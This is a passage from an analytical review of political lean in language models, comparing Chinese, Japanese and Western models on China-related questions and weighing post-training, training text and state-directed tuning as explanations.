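Individual models varied widely around the averages. Two of the Japanese models never used the phrases, while the others used them in 11 and 35.7 per cent of answers. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 used them in 21.3 per cent, and Baichuan 7B, a Chinese model, never did. Many of the questions are also requests for help with wrongdoing, such as using false information to win support for Uyghur independence, and a cautious model might decline these regardless of any leaning on Xinjiang.

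The keyword count can also miss answers that state the official position without apologising, and these answers are the clearest evidence of inheritance. An answer from one Japanese model called Taiwan "an inseparable part of China", and an answer from another called the Uyghur independence movement illegal and violent. A Japanese company had no obvious reason to add these views, so they very probably came from Qwen.

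Ito and Takaguchi also read the answers and found that the other two models had lost much of this character. They can't explain why, since all four models had received further training on Japanese text. They don't name the models, so readers can't compare each one with the version of Qwen it came from. In Ozerov's newer tests, some retrained Qwen models also lean less towards Beijing, but the original lean can still reappear. Neither study shows whether the left-libertarian lean on generic questions passes from one model to the next.

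### The best explanation for each half of the pattern

The best explanation for the lean that Chinese and Western models share on generic questions is a combination of similar post-training and similar training text. Post-training clearly makes the lean visible in Western models, but whether it creates the lean is unsettled. It is reasonable to infer that post-training has the same effect in Chinese models, because their scores are similar and Chinese and Western safety requirements overlap, but no experiment has tested this. Chinese political rules are a poor explanation for the shared lean, because Western models have it without those rules.

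The differences over China must have at least two causes, and Lim and Röttger's writing tasks give a rough idea of their sizes. Switching from English to Chinese raised net support on China issues by about 26 points in the American models and 41 in the Chinese ones. Causes common to all developers, such as state media on the Chinese web and inferences about the user, could account for the 26 points. The evidence that state media contribute is fairly strong because it includes an experiment as well as comparisons of commercial models.

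The other 15 points, and the 9 points by which the Chinese models were already more favourable in English, must come from something specific to Chinese developers. The most likely cause is deliberate tuning and selection of text under Chinese rules. This would explain why refusals are concentrated on forbidden subjects and why DeepSeek's English answers contain official phrases, and the Japanese models show that at least some of the effect is in the weights. But this is still a judgement about which explanation fits best. Confirming it would require training the same model with and without the Chinese requirements, which only a developer could easily do.
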